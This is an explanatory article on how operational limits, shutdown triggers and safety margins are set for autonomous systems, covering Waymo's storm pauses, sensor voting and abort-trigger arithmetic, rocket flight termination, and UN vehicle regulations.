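# Operational limits and shutdown triggers in autonomous systems, and what they cost in usefulness

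## What operational limits and shutdown triggers are

An operational limit is a stated bound on where, when or how an autonomous system may operate, such as a top speed, a service area or a weather condition. A trigger is the measured condition, or the order, that makes the system stop, slow down or hand over control. Driverless cars, drones, insulin pumps, weapons and software agents all run inside limits, and many stop when they reach one. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, define autonomous systems as those that can take decisions free from direct human control. With no driver or pilot on hand to notice that conditions have turned bad, somebody has to decide beforehand which conditions are acceptable and write them down as operational limits.

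Limits have drawbacks. An autonomous taxi that isn't allowed to run in storms can't carry passengers during them, and one that stops in the wrong place can become a hazard.

### One taxi in heavy rain

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets across the San Francisco Bay Area, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. One of the taxis stopped at the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and blocked traffic for a while, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The stop was one step in a sequence that starts with setting a limit and ends with a restart.

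Waymo had set the limit months earlier, in May. After some of its cars had driven onto flooded roads in Texas, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened its weather constraints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). For a limit to work, conditions have to be checked against it, which the car does with its sensors and the company does by monitoring the weather. Waymo says it follows forecasts, alerts and live conditions, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Its cars can drive in heavy rain, but it may pause them when the rain is intense or flash flooding is possible.

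When the reading passes the limit, the trigger fires and normal operation ends. This event is called a trip. On Oak Street the trigger was presumably standing water, but Waymo had not yet commented when Engadget published *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

The fallback is what the system does after a shutdown trigger trips, such as pulling over, returning home, or giving control to a person. The Oak Street taxi stood still in the road. Engadget reported that elsewhere in the city, a Waymo idled in the middle of a street and its rider was told to stay inside.

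Waymo paused its whole service at about 11 a.m. It told users in its app that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". This is a restart condition, meaning what somebody must show or do before a stopped system may run again. It contained no numbers, so a person had to judge when both parts were met. The taxis came back the next morning. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, adds that Waymo had monitored the storm for hours, cut its fleet size and stayed in touch with local emergency managers to settle when conditions were safe enough.

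### Missed trips, false trips and the margin

Any link in the chain can fail, including the limit that a sensor reading is compared with. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its system detected the water and slowed down, but the car still drove in because the software had no hard-stop condition for water in its path, The Next Web reported. The current swept the car into a creek. This was a missed trip, meaning that a hazard was present and the system failed to trip.

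A month later in Atlanta, a Waymo drove into a flooded street because of a different weakness. Waymo had by then added restrictions for times of raised flood risk, but the trigger depended on an official alert, and streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued its flash flood alert.

A false trip is the opposite error, a trip when no hazard called for one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, includes an example in its discussion of remote assistance. A driverless vehicle detects an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over, and stops. A person elsewhere looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. This is remote assistance because the person only gives advice or confirmation and the vehicle otherwise drives itself. If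 the person steered or braked, SAE International would call it remote driving.

The margin is the distance between the point at which a system stops and the point at which harm becomes likely. If 30 centimetres of water would stall a taxi and its software keeps it out of anything deeper than 10, the margin is 20 centimetres. With a wider margin, the taxi drives into fewer dangerous floods but stops for more harmless puddles. Choosing the stopping point is a separate engineering problem. A margin can also be a length of time. If Waymo halts its fleet a day before the rain, the margin is a day.

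False trips by a whole fleet are harder to recognise than the empty bag, because once the cars are in their depots, nobody can observe what they would have done on the road.

### The operational design domain and the minimal risk condition

SAE International, a professional association of engineers, uses the term "operational design domain" for the full set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Its document J3016 lists weather, geography and time of day among those conditions, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In one of its examples, three operational limits make up the domain: the vehicle is for use only inside a military base, only in daylight, and only up to 25 mph.

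The companion standard, *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023), from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how developers should describe such a domain. It sorts conditions into fixed scenery (roads, junctions, traffic lights), the environment (weather, light, data connection) and things that move. Each boundary has to be objective. A developer whose system can handle only light rain should specify rain below 2.5 millimetres an hour, because "rain" alone would include downpours. A boundary can also include a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

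ISO also distinguishes the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the real environment where somebody wants to use the vehicle, and the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. If the target domain extends beyond the design domain, people want journeys that the vehicle cannot make, and if current conditions move outside the design domain, the vehicle needs a fallback. ISO concedes that no practical definition will capture every circumstance on a real road, so a fallback is necessary however carefully the developer defines the design domain.

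A system need not trip whenever it briefly reaches its operating boundary. SAE International describes a highway system that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system relies on its map and the vehicle ahead, but if they stay faded for longer, it asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. ISO says the system should monitor conditions so that it can forecast an approaching boundary early enough to respond. It allows three responses: handing over to a person who is standing by, coming to a stop, or switching to a degraded mode with lower performance. The degraded mode amounts to a graded limit, which means the system responds to rising risk with milder steps, such as slowing down, before a full stop. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in dry conditions and 40 km/h in rain.

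If the vehicle has to stop, the aim is a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a journey cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 on SAE International's scale of automation, a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the vehicle to that state. At Level 4, which includes taxis with no one in the driver's seat, the system must be able to do this without human help. The vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its current path or by driving back to the depot.

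A "minimal risk" stop can still be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) deliberately avoids the phrase "safe condition" because the risk that remains after a stop can be higher than society accepts. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill in a live traffic lane is stable but may still cause a rear-end crash.

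This also applies beyond cars. Hawkins and colleagues split the safety argument for autonomous systems in general into two claims, that the system is safe enough inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe enough outside it. The second claim covers both planned handovers to a human and unplanned excursions. On this view, developers must define the limits and also show that the system remains safe enough beyond them.

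### Where the trigger sits

A shutdown trigger can be built into the machine, or controlled by the operator who watches a fleet or by a public authority. These types differ in what they can detect, how much they stop, and who decides on the restart.

A trigger in the machine relies on what its sensors detect at one spot. It can fire within moments, but it cannot respond to anything the sensors cannot measure. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech explained in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that rain can scatter a car's laser light and that cars generally lack the equipment to measure a puddle's depth precisely. A fixed threshold for water depth, like the 10 centimetres above, is therefore only as reliable as the software's depth estimate.

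An operator's staff can act on a forecast that no car can sense, but they usually stop service across a whole city. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo paused its service there on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. Every car in the area stopped serving riders, including any on dry ground. The fallback also changes when many cars must stop at once. During a power cut the weekend before, Waymo had directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves, according to the company's account in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025).

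A trigger can be a legal order from a public authority. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents around construction sites and emergency vehicles. This trigger came from outside the cars, and Waymo could not lift the order itself. An authority can also make an informal request. During the power cut of December 2025, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and the company complied, he said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

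In practice, it is often hard to separate the operator's decision from the authority's. Waymo paused its Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November 2026, this time because of a forecast. The company called the decision proactive. It followed several days of talks with the city, and the mayor announced it alongside his own advice to avoid unnecessary travel. Formally, the decision was Waymo's, but it is unclear how free the company was to keep the service running.

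### How much use is left

"Usefulness" is too vague to weigh against harm until it has measurable parts. Two will do for a start. Coverage is the share of the wanted tasks that fall inside the system's limits. Availability is the share of time in which the system is able to work when people want it:

availability = working time / (working time + stopped time)

If the pause of 18 November ran from 11 a.m. to 7 a.m. the next day, it lasted 20 hours. With no other stops in a 30-day month of round-the-clock service, availability would be 700 / (700 + 20), or about 97.2%.

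The share of all demand that the system serves is then the product of the two parts:

useful share = coverage × availability

A hypothetical taxi service with 60% coverage and 95% availability has a useful share of 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. Out of 1,000 ride requests, 400 fall outside its limits, for example because they need a freeway or end beyond the service area. Another 30 arrive while the service is stopped, so it carries 570 riders. Eliminating every stop would add 30 rides, while widening coverage from 60% to 70% at the same availability would add 95. For a system with narrow limits and few stops, widening coverage may matter more than preventing stops.

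Availability may fall as the service expands, because new territory can bring harder conditions and more shutdowns. With 70% coverage and 85% availability, the useful share is 59.5%, and most of the gain from expanding is lost. At 80% availability, the share is 56%, and the wider service carries fewer people than the narrow one did.

The formula also holds only if demand is average during stops. If 10% of requests come in the 5% of hours when the taxis are stopped, which is plausible when rain sends people looking for a ride, the same service carries 540 riders instead of 570. Because availability is an average, 95% over a year can mean 72 minutes lost every day or 18 days lost in a row.

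The useful share also measures only rides, so it leaves out harms such as those to the rider stranded in floodwater in Atlanta, for whom Waymo had to send a human driver, and to the traffic that had to go around a stationary car in San Francisco. A full account has to compare lost service with the harm that a limit prevents and the harm that the stop itself causes. For any limit, the question is when making it stricter reduces harm, and when it mostly removes service or moves the harm to someone else.

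The pause of 23 November shows how hard that question can be to answer even for a single day. High-tide flooding was possible along the coast from that Monday on, and the pause kept the taxis away from it. But the storm was due on Tuesday and Wednesday, and World Journal reported that the latest forecast was milder than the mayor's first warning. Lurie had urged residents to use Monday for their errands and holiday travel, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The driverless taxis were off the road from 4 a.m. that day, and some of the people who would have ridden in them presumably drove themselves.

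## How the point at which a system stops is chosen

A wider margin reduces missed trips but causes more false ones. To decide how wide to make it, whoever sets the stopping point needs to know how likely a hazard is and how bad each kind of error would be.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose a monitor estimates that a hazard is present with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed one. If the system stops, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has stopped for nothing, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × F. If it carries on, the expected cost is p × M. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

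p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed trip is a thousand times as bad as a false one (F = 1, M = 1,000), the system should stop once p passes 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, about 999 stops in 1,000 are false, but stopping is still the right policy. If fear of blame leads the operator to give M ten times as much weight, the threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, so they can be measured in dollars or injuries as long as both use the same unit.

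M includes only the harm a stop would have prevented. If half the accidents would happen even after a stop, M is 500 instead of 1,000 and the threshold doubles to about 0.2%. F includes all the losses caused by a needless stop, including losses to people who have nothing to do with the system.

### Rare hazards and frequent false trips

Most hazards are rare, which makes even a good monitor wrong most of the times it fires. Take one that checks conditions once a minute. A hazard is present in 1 of every 100,000 minutes, the monitor catches 99% of hazards, and it gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe minutes. Over 100,000 minutes, the expected numbers are:

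true trips = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false trips = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

About 100 trips are false for each true one. A machine running continuously would make about 1.4 false stops a day and would stop for a real hazard about once every 100,000 minutes, or roughly ten weeks.

The monitor may still be well set. When it fires, the probability of a hazard is 0.99/101, or about 1%, which is ten times the threshold for M = 1,000. The 100 false trips lose 100 units, and the true one prevents a loss of 990. If M were 50, the threshold would be about 2%, and the operator would do better to switch the monitor off.

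If the system trips only when two independent monitors with these error rates agree, false alarms fall from 1 in 1,000 safe minutes to 1 in a million, and there are about ten true trips for each false one. However, the share of missed hazards doubles, from 1% to 2%. These figures also assume that the monitors make their mistakes independently, which two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen would not.

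### Setting a threshold on a sensor reading

Engineers usually measure a pressure, a temperature or a distance rather than p itself, and have to pick the value at which the system stops. In *Application of Fault Management Theory*, Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson describe how they approached this for the Space Launch System, NASA's heavy rocket for carrying astronauts. Readings from a healthy rocket and a failing one can overlap. When they do, a threshold that catches nearly every failure will also be triggered on some healthy flights. Where the overlap is large, Lo and colleagues suggest monitoring a different quantity or adding a second one.

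Moving a threshold often affects when the system detects a failure more than whether it does. Many failures push a reading further from normal over time, so with a more tolerant threshold the system detects the same failure later. The delay leaves less time to get the crew away, which is acceptable if enough remains.

*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, gives a worked example in which four sensors measure the pressure in a propellant tank. Normal pressure is 40 pounds per square inch (psi), and the trigger fires if the average of the four readings stays below 25 psi for a set period. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 0.75 psi, so the threshold is 20 standard deviations below normal and noise alone will practically never set off the trigger.

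Broken sensors can cause a needless abort or prevent a necessary one. Suppose a rocket aborts when the average reading from four pressure sensors falls too low, and the normal pressure is 40 psi. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average drops to 30 psi, which is not low enough to trigger an abort. If two read zero, the average is 20 psi and the rocket aborts for no reason. A single faulty sensor is enough to prevent a necessary abort. If a leak lowers the true pressure to 20 psi while one sensor is stuck at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 psi and the rocket doesn't abort.

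### Voting between sensors

A system can combine its sensors' readings by voting instead of averaging. In "two of three" voting, the system stops when at least two of its three sensors signal a hazard. Engineers write this as 2oo3, and a single-sensor system as 1oo1.

Each arrangement has two error rates: the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance of a missed trip when a hazard arises, and the false trip rate. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) derives the standard approximations for the probability of failure on demand, and *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the formulas for the false trip rate. In the table, D is the rate at which one sensor fails silently and would not respond to a hazard, and T is the time between tests. S is the rate at which one sensor gives a false signal, and R is the time needed to repair the sensor.

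| Voting | The system trips when | Failure on demand | False trip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | the only sensor signals | DT / 2 | S |
| 1oo2 | either of two sensors signals | (DT)² / 3 | 2S |
| 2oo2 | both sensors signal | DT | 2S²R |
| 2oo3 | any two of three sensors signal | (DT)² | 6S²R |

The formulas follow from how many sensors must fail to block a trip. A single sensor fails silently between two tests with a probability of about DT and then stays broken for half the interval on average, which gives DT/2. With 1oo2 voting, the system misses a trip only if both sensors are broken, so the probability is far smaller. With 2oo2, one broken sensor is enough to block the trip, so the risk is twice that of a single sensor.

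False trips are more common with 1oo2 than with 2oo2. With 1oo2, either sensor can stop the system by mistake, so the false-trip rate is double that of a single sensor. With 2oo2, a false trip happens only if the second sensor gives a false signal while the first is still waiting for repair. 2oo3 performs well against both false trips and failures to stop, because it takes two faults to cause either error.

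Suppose each sensor fails silently once per million hours and gives a false signal ten times per million hours. Staff test the sensors once a year (8,760 hours) and repair a sensor within 24 hours of a false signal.

| Voting | Missed trips | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1 in 228 hazards | 11 years |
| 1oo2 | 1 in 39,000 hazards | 5.7 years |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 114 hazards | 24,000 years |
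| 2oo3 | 1 in 13,000 hazards | 7,900 years |

The longest times are not believable because the formulas in this form leave out common causes, which are faults that disable several sensors at once, such as wrong calibration, ice or the loss of a shared power supply. The usual correction assumes that a fixed share of failures hits every sensor together. If that share is 10%, the risk of a missed trip with 2oo3 rises from 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 2,000, and common causes account for about 87% of that risk, a figure Lundteigen and Rausand also reach. False trips rise from one in 7,900 years to one in about 113 years. Both errors are still about nine or ten times less likely with 2oo3 than with a single sensor, but adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor would do little about the faults they all share.

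Staff notice a false trip immediately, but a silent sensor failure goes undetected until the next test or hazard. The risk of a missed trip therefore depends heavily on how often staff test the sensors.

Shared faults also dominate in the tank-pressure example. Melcher and colleagues calculated a chance of about 5.7 in 10 million of a false abort during a ten-minute flight, and 3.7 in 10 million of a missed abort if the pressure really was low. Every leading contributor was a common cause, and independent failures of single components were negligible. About three quarters of the false-abort risk came from the flight computers' hardware failing together, so software that discards implausible sensor readings cut that risk by only about 11%. Because some of the failure rates are fictitious, these figures illustrate the method and aren't estimates for a real rocket.

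### False trips in process plants

Oil, gas and chemical plants have used automatic stops for decades. Their safety instrumented systems use sensors, a logic unit and valves to shut a process down when a reading passes a limit. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separate three events that people tend to lump together: a component acts without cause, the safety system trips without cause, and the plant shuts down without cause. With two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, the system trips only when at least two of three sensors signal a problem, so a single false signal from one sensor doesn't trip it.

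A system can trip falsely even when no part is broken. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of a detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for a fire. A detector may also correctly detect a flame that comes from a welder at work. Voting may not help in either case, since three detectors facing the same welder would probably all detect the flame.

The international standard IEC 61508 classes a needless trip as a "safe failure" because the equipment ends up in its safe state. But shutdown and start-up stress equipment, and the risk of an accident rises during start-up. Some needless trips are also dangerous in themselves. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and a valve that closes by mistake at the outlet of a production separator, a vessel that receives a continuous flow from a well.

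A related standard, IEC 61511, does require designers to state the highest false trip rate they will allow for each safety function. According to Ye, safety engineers often ignore this requirement because they are preoccupied with missed trips, and neither standard gives a formula for the false trip rate. He warns that frequent false trips erode operators' trust, and that they may then bypass the safety function temporarily or permanently.

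A bypass can undo all the benefit of voting. If operators disable the 2oo3 system above for one week a year, it misses every hazard in that week, which adds 1.9 percentage points to its probability of failure on demand, compared with 0.05 from the sensors. A design with slightly more missed trips but far fewer false trips could therefore be safer in use, if it keeps operators from switching it off.

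### Abort triggers for crewed rockets

A rocket can explode too quickly for a person to react, so on the Space Launch System a computer can start the escape. An abort trigger detects a failure that threatens the crew and sends a recommendation to the capsule, which in urgent cases separates and flies away automatically. To limit false aborts, a trigger generally needs one measurement to detect the failure and another to confirm it.

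Lo and colleagues value each trigger by the probability that it detects a failure and the crew then escapes safely. In their example, which uses invented numbers, a failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 flights. Two primary triggers and a backup together detect 99.95% of these failures, but the crew survives only about 76.5% of those detected. The escape succeeds 90% of the time after the first trigger, 40% after the second, which fires half a second later, and 10% after the backup, which fires later still. In the cost-ratio rule, M shrinks as the delay grows because a later stop prevents less harm.

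A false abort ends a crewed flight that would have succeeded. The flight may cost up to a billion dollars, and aborting it could put the whole programme at risk. The abort also endangers the crew, since the escape motor may not fire or the parachutes may not open. Lo and colleagues subtract this risk to the crew from a trigger's benefit. They also say to stop adding triggers once the extra chance of saving the crew is nearly as small as the extra chance of losing a mission to a false abort.

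Taken literally, that stopping rule gives a lost mission the same weight as a lost crew, instead of one-thousandth of the weight. NASA didn't carry out the full trigger-by-trigger analysis, which would have taken too much time and effort. But Lo and colleagues say NASA had not biased its thresholds so far towards crew safety that false aborts became a large risk, partly because astronauts have accepted the high risks of spaceflight. They say the right balance is still debated.

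*Knowing When to Stop* (Fussell and Rahaman, 2018), a NASA presentation, shows how much the ratio matters by comparing four sensor designs. The failure rates are notional, but Fussell and Rahaman consider them realistic.

| Design | Fails to abort | Aborts for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 |
| Two sensors, either can trigger | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 330,000 |
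| Four sensors, three must agree | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Added check on a different quantity | less than 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 250,000 |

Adding a second sensor doubles the false aborts, as the 1oo2 formula predicts, but reduces failures to abort by a factor of only 14. If the two sensors failed independently, both would fail in about 1 of 14 billion cases, so nearly all of the remaining risk comes from faults that affect both sensors. Checking a different quantity, such as temperature alongside pressure, largely avoids these faults.

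Fussell and Rahaman prefer voting among four sensors because it has the lowest total of failures to abort and false aborts, though it adds weight and cost. They also warn against fixing one error alone. In a hypothetical redesign, adding the independent check to a two-sensor system almost eliminates failures to abort, but false aborts and more complicated software raise the overall risk from 1 in 210,000 to 1 in 190,000.

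These totals, however, count both errors equally. If a failure to abort is ten times as bad as a false abort, the independent check has the lowest weighted risk before software faults are counted, about 40% of the four-sensor design's. However, a silently broken sensor does harm only on a flight with a real emergency, while a false abort can spoil any flight. Engineers have to decide on F, M and the likelihood of an emergency before they can rank the designs.

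### The Electron flight of May 2017

Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket lifted off from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes later, when the rocket was at an altitude of 224 km, range safety equipment on the ground lost contact with it. Safety officials then ended the flight, as their standard procedures required, according to the company's account in SpaceNews. Electron's termination system shuts down the engines (Los Angeles Times, *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says*, 2017). The officials acted because of a "data loss time out", not because of any sign that the rocket had left its course.

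Rocket Lab says the rocket was on course to reach orbit. A contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction, a technique for repairing corrupted data, in the device that turned radio signals into position data for the officials. Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed the loss on that incorrect setting.

The company's evidence is good, although it had an obvious interest in clearing its rocket. Its own receivers had no similar data loss during the flight, and the problem went away when investigators replayed the raw radio recordings through correctly configured equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which licensed the launch, oversaw the investigation. According to The Space Review, Electron made 11 successful launches in a row from early 2018, which is consistent with the company's explanation but does not prove it.

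This was a false trip, but the officials may still have made the right decision given what they knew. Without position data, they could not rule out that the rocket was heading somewhere dangerous. Even a small probability of a crash among people would justify a stop, since stopping meant losing only an uncrewed test rocket.

The weakness was in the data supply. The flight would have continued if the procedure had required both the contractor's equipment and Rocket Lab's to lose the signal before termination. That rule amounts to 2oo2 voting, which has the drawback shown in the table. One receiver that wrongly kept reporting a normal flight could block a necessary termination.

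A false trip does much more harm when people are on board. A flight termination system protects the public and property on the ground, and crew safety is an added consideration, according to NASA's *Safety Considerations when Repurposing Commercially Available Flight Termination Systems* (2023). NASA explains elsewhere that automatic systems for uncrewed rockets are generally biased towards destroying the vehicle when they develop a fault themselves, because a system that stopped working could no longer protect the public. On a crewed rocket, no single fault may destroy the vehicle, and the system may need to delay destruction until the crew has escaped. Engineers who move a termination system between the two kinds of rocket therefore have to reconsider its triggers, even if the danger to the public is the same.

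### Who pays for a false trip

The cost-ratio rule gives a sensible threshold only if F includes the losses an unnecessary stop causes everyone, but whoever chooses the trigger may count only their own. When a driverless taxi stops unnecessarily in a traffic lane, the operator loses a fare and may have to pay for a recovery crew, while other road users are delayed and risk a rear-end crash.

Suppose a false trip causes a loss of 1 to the operator and 9 to everyone else. If M is 1,000, an operator counting only its own loss will set the taxi to stop at a hazard probability of 0.1%. Counting the full loss of 10 puts the right threshold at 10/1,010, or about 1%. When p is between those two values, the taxi stops even though driving on would do less expected harm.

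Engineers can also set F too low without any conflict of interest. A label such as "safe failure" encourages them to put the loss from a needless stop at zero, and with F = 0 the rule stops the system at any probability of a hazard, however small. Some of the losses also occur later and are recorded by another department, such as an accident during a restart or a failure to shut down after staff have bypassed the trigger.

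An operator can also be biased toward stopping too rarely, when outsiders bear the harm from missed trips. If the taxi operator would pay for only a tenth of the harm from a crash, it would count M as 100. With its own F of 1, it would then stop at a probability of about 1%. This matches the right threshold in this example only because the operator has ignored nine tenths of both M and F. If a false trip harmed nobody else, the right threshold would be 0.1%, and the operator's taxis would keep driving at risks up to ten times as high.

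## How law puts numbers on limits

An operator that counts only its own losses can choose a stopping point that is wrong for everybody else, and law is the usual remedy. But legislators mostly write safety duties in words rather than numbers. California's rules for driverless cars depend on whether a system poses an "unreasonable risk", which the law firm Covington (2026) notes the rules don't define. Software needs a number to compare with its sensor readings, so somebody has to turn the duty into one.

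### From a duty to a threshold

The European Union's 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that a system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The rule sets parameters for those traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept. It also gives an indicative target of one death in 10 million hours of operation, which a manufacturer may replace with another measure if it can defend the choice.

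That target is for the whole vehicle, and engineers still have to divide it among hazards. Suppose a manufacturer gives a tenth of it to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, which allows one such death in 100 million hours. If a pedestrian steps out once in 1,000 hours, and a failure to brake would kill one time in 10, then

allowed share of missed trips = (1 / 100,000,000) / (1/1,000 × 1/10) = 1/10,000

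The engineers can now choose sensors, voting and thresholds that miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians. Only the first figure came from the law, and the rest are the manufacturer's estimates. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as estimated, the same duty would require missing no more than 1 in 100,000. A cautious manufacturer will therefore pick pessimistic estimates, which adds a safety margin that may not be recorded.

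### UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping

Regulators can also do the arithmetic themselves and print the result in the rule. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat looks away, ready to take over on request. The general duty is that the system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower vehicle cutting in from the next lane, the original text gives "preventable" an exact meaning. The system has to avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

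v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car is doing 60 km/h and the other vehicle 40, v is 5.6 and the result is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 metres. If the gap is smaller, the formula doesn't require the system to avoid the crash.

The regulation at first allowed these systems to operate only at up to 60 km/h, according to *UN R157*, an entry in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle rules. On a motorway, that largely confined them to traffic jams. The first version also covered only passenger cars. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry reports that the drafters accepted this restriction so that they could finish on time. The restriction did not depend on a finding that automated lorries were too dangerous.

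Germany proposed a maximum of 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the original regulation entered into force. Experts from ten other countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the higher limit in June 2022. The same amendments, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, added provisions on lane changes, emergency vehicles, data collection and the manoeuvre that brings the car to a stop.

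There was hardly any safety record to support the change. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under the regulation in December 2021 and started selling its system in Germany in May 2022, a month before the vote. The case for 130 km/h had to rest mainly on engineering, and part of it is visible in the amended text, which ties the permitted speed to how far ahead the sensors can detect an obstacle. A car needs a range of at least 46 metres for 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. The second figure fits a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared:

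stopping distance = 36.1 × 0.5 + 36.1² / (2 × 5) ≈ 148 metres

At 60 km/h the same calculation gives 36 metres, so the margin is 10 metres at the lower speed and only 2 at the higher one. The braking assumption leaves some reserve, because a car on a dry road can usually brake much harder.

Tying speed to sensor range has an advantage over a single cap because manufacturers with better sensors can offer higher speeds, while those with weaker sensors stay at 60 km/h. But the calculation covers only obstacles and brakes, not whether a person who has been reading will take over in time at 130 km/h, when the car has 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60.

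### How margins add up

A legal maximum is often higher than the limit customers get. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz raised its system's top speed to 95 km/h in 2025, which is 73% of what Regulation 157 allows. The gap may reflect the hardware as much as caution, but any organisation involved in setting a machine's limits can add its own safety margin.

Suppose tests show that a vehicle is safe up to 100 km/h. The regulator takes off 10% in case the tests overstated the safe speed. A standards body takes another 10% off the regulator's figure to allow for differences between vehicles. The manufacturer then takes 10% off that figure for sensor errors, and the operator takes 10% off the manufacturer's figure for worn tyres.

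| After the margin of | Speed limit | Braking distance, compared with 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| the regulator | 90 km/h | 81% |
| the standards body | 81 km/h | 66% |
| the manufacturer | 73 km/h | 53% |
| the operator | 66 km/h | 43% |

The vehicle keeps about 66% of its original range (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656). Each organisation chose a 10% margin, but together the margins cut the range by about 34%, which none of them chose. Braking distance falls by even more because it grows with the square of speed.

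The loss grows further when several conditions have limits. If the permitted ranges of speed, rain and darkness each shrink to 65.6%, and the journeys users want are spread evenly over the three ranges, the share of those journeys covered falls to 0.656³, or 28%. Real journeys cluster in mild conditions, so the loss would usually be smaller.

Margins multiply in this way only if each organisation treats the figure it receives as the point of danger. If all four instead subtract 10% from the test result of 100 km/h, they all arrive at a limit of 90. That limit is too high if the four are guarding against different errors. But independent errors rarely all go the wrong way together, and when they are of similar size, engineers commonly combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Four errors of 10% then call for a joint margin of 20%, which gives a limit of 80 km/h. If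 the organisations don't share the information needed to do this, their multiplied margins lower the limit to 66 km/h.

A regulator can't inspect every tyre, and an operator can't know how honest the manufacturer's tests were, so each may have good reason to distrust the figure it receives and add its own margin, even at some loss of usefulness. They could still avoid double counting if everyone who passed on a limit also stated how much margin it included and what the margin was for.

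### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026 WP.29 approved rules for automated driving in general, from Level 3 upwards. Countries voted twice on the same requirements because they belong to two overlapping treaties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in one vote, which was unanimous. That agreement lets a manufacturer with approval in one country sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted under a 1998 agreement, which does not make one country's approval valid in the others.

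Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two versions also differ in legal force. The 1958 version binds the countries that apply it, while the 1998 version, now called Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, countries that signed the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt all or part of a template, or explain in writing why they can't.

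In late November 2026 the binding version, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave its expected start as about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

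The regulation's two main tests are that the system is free of unreasonable risk and that it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers have to argue this in a safety case, a structured set of claims backed by evidence. They also need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a data recorder in the vehicle and a process for monitoring and reporting what happens on the road.

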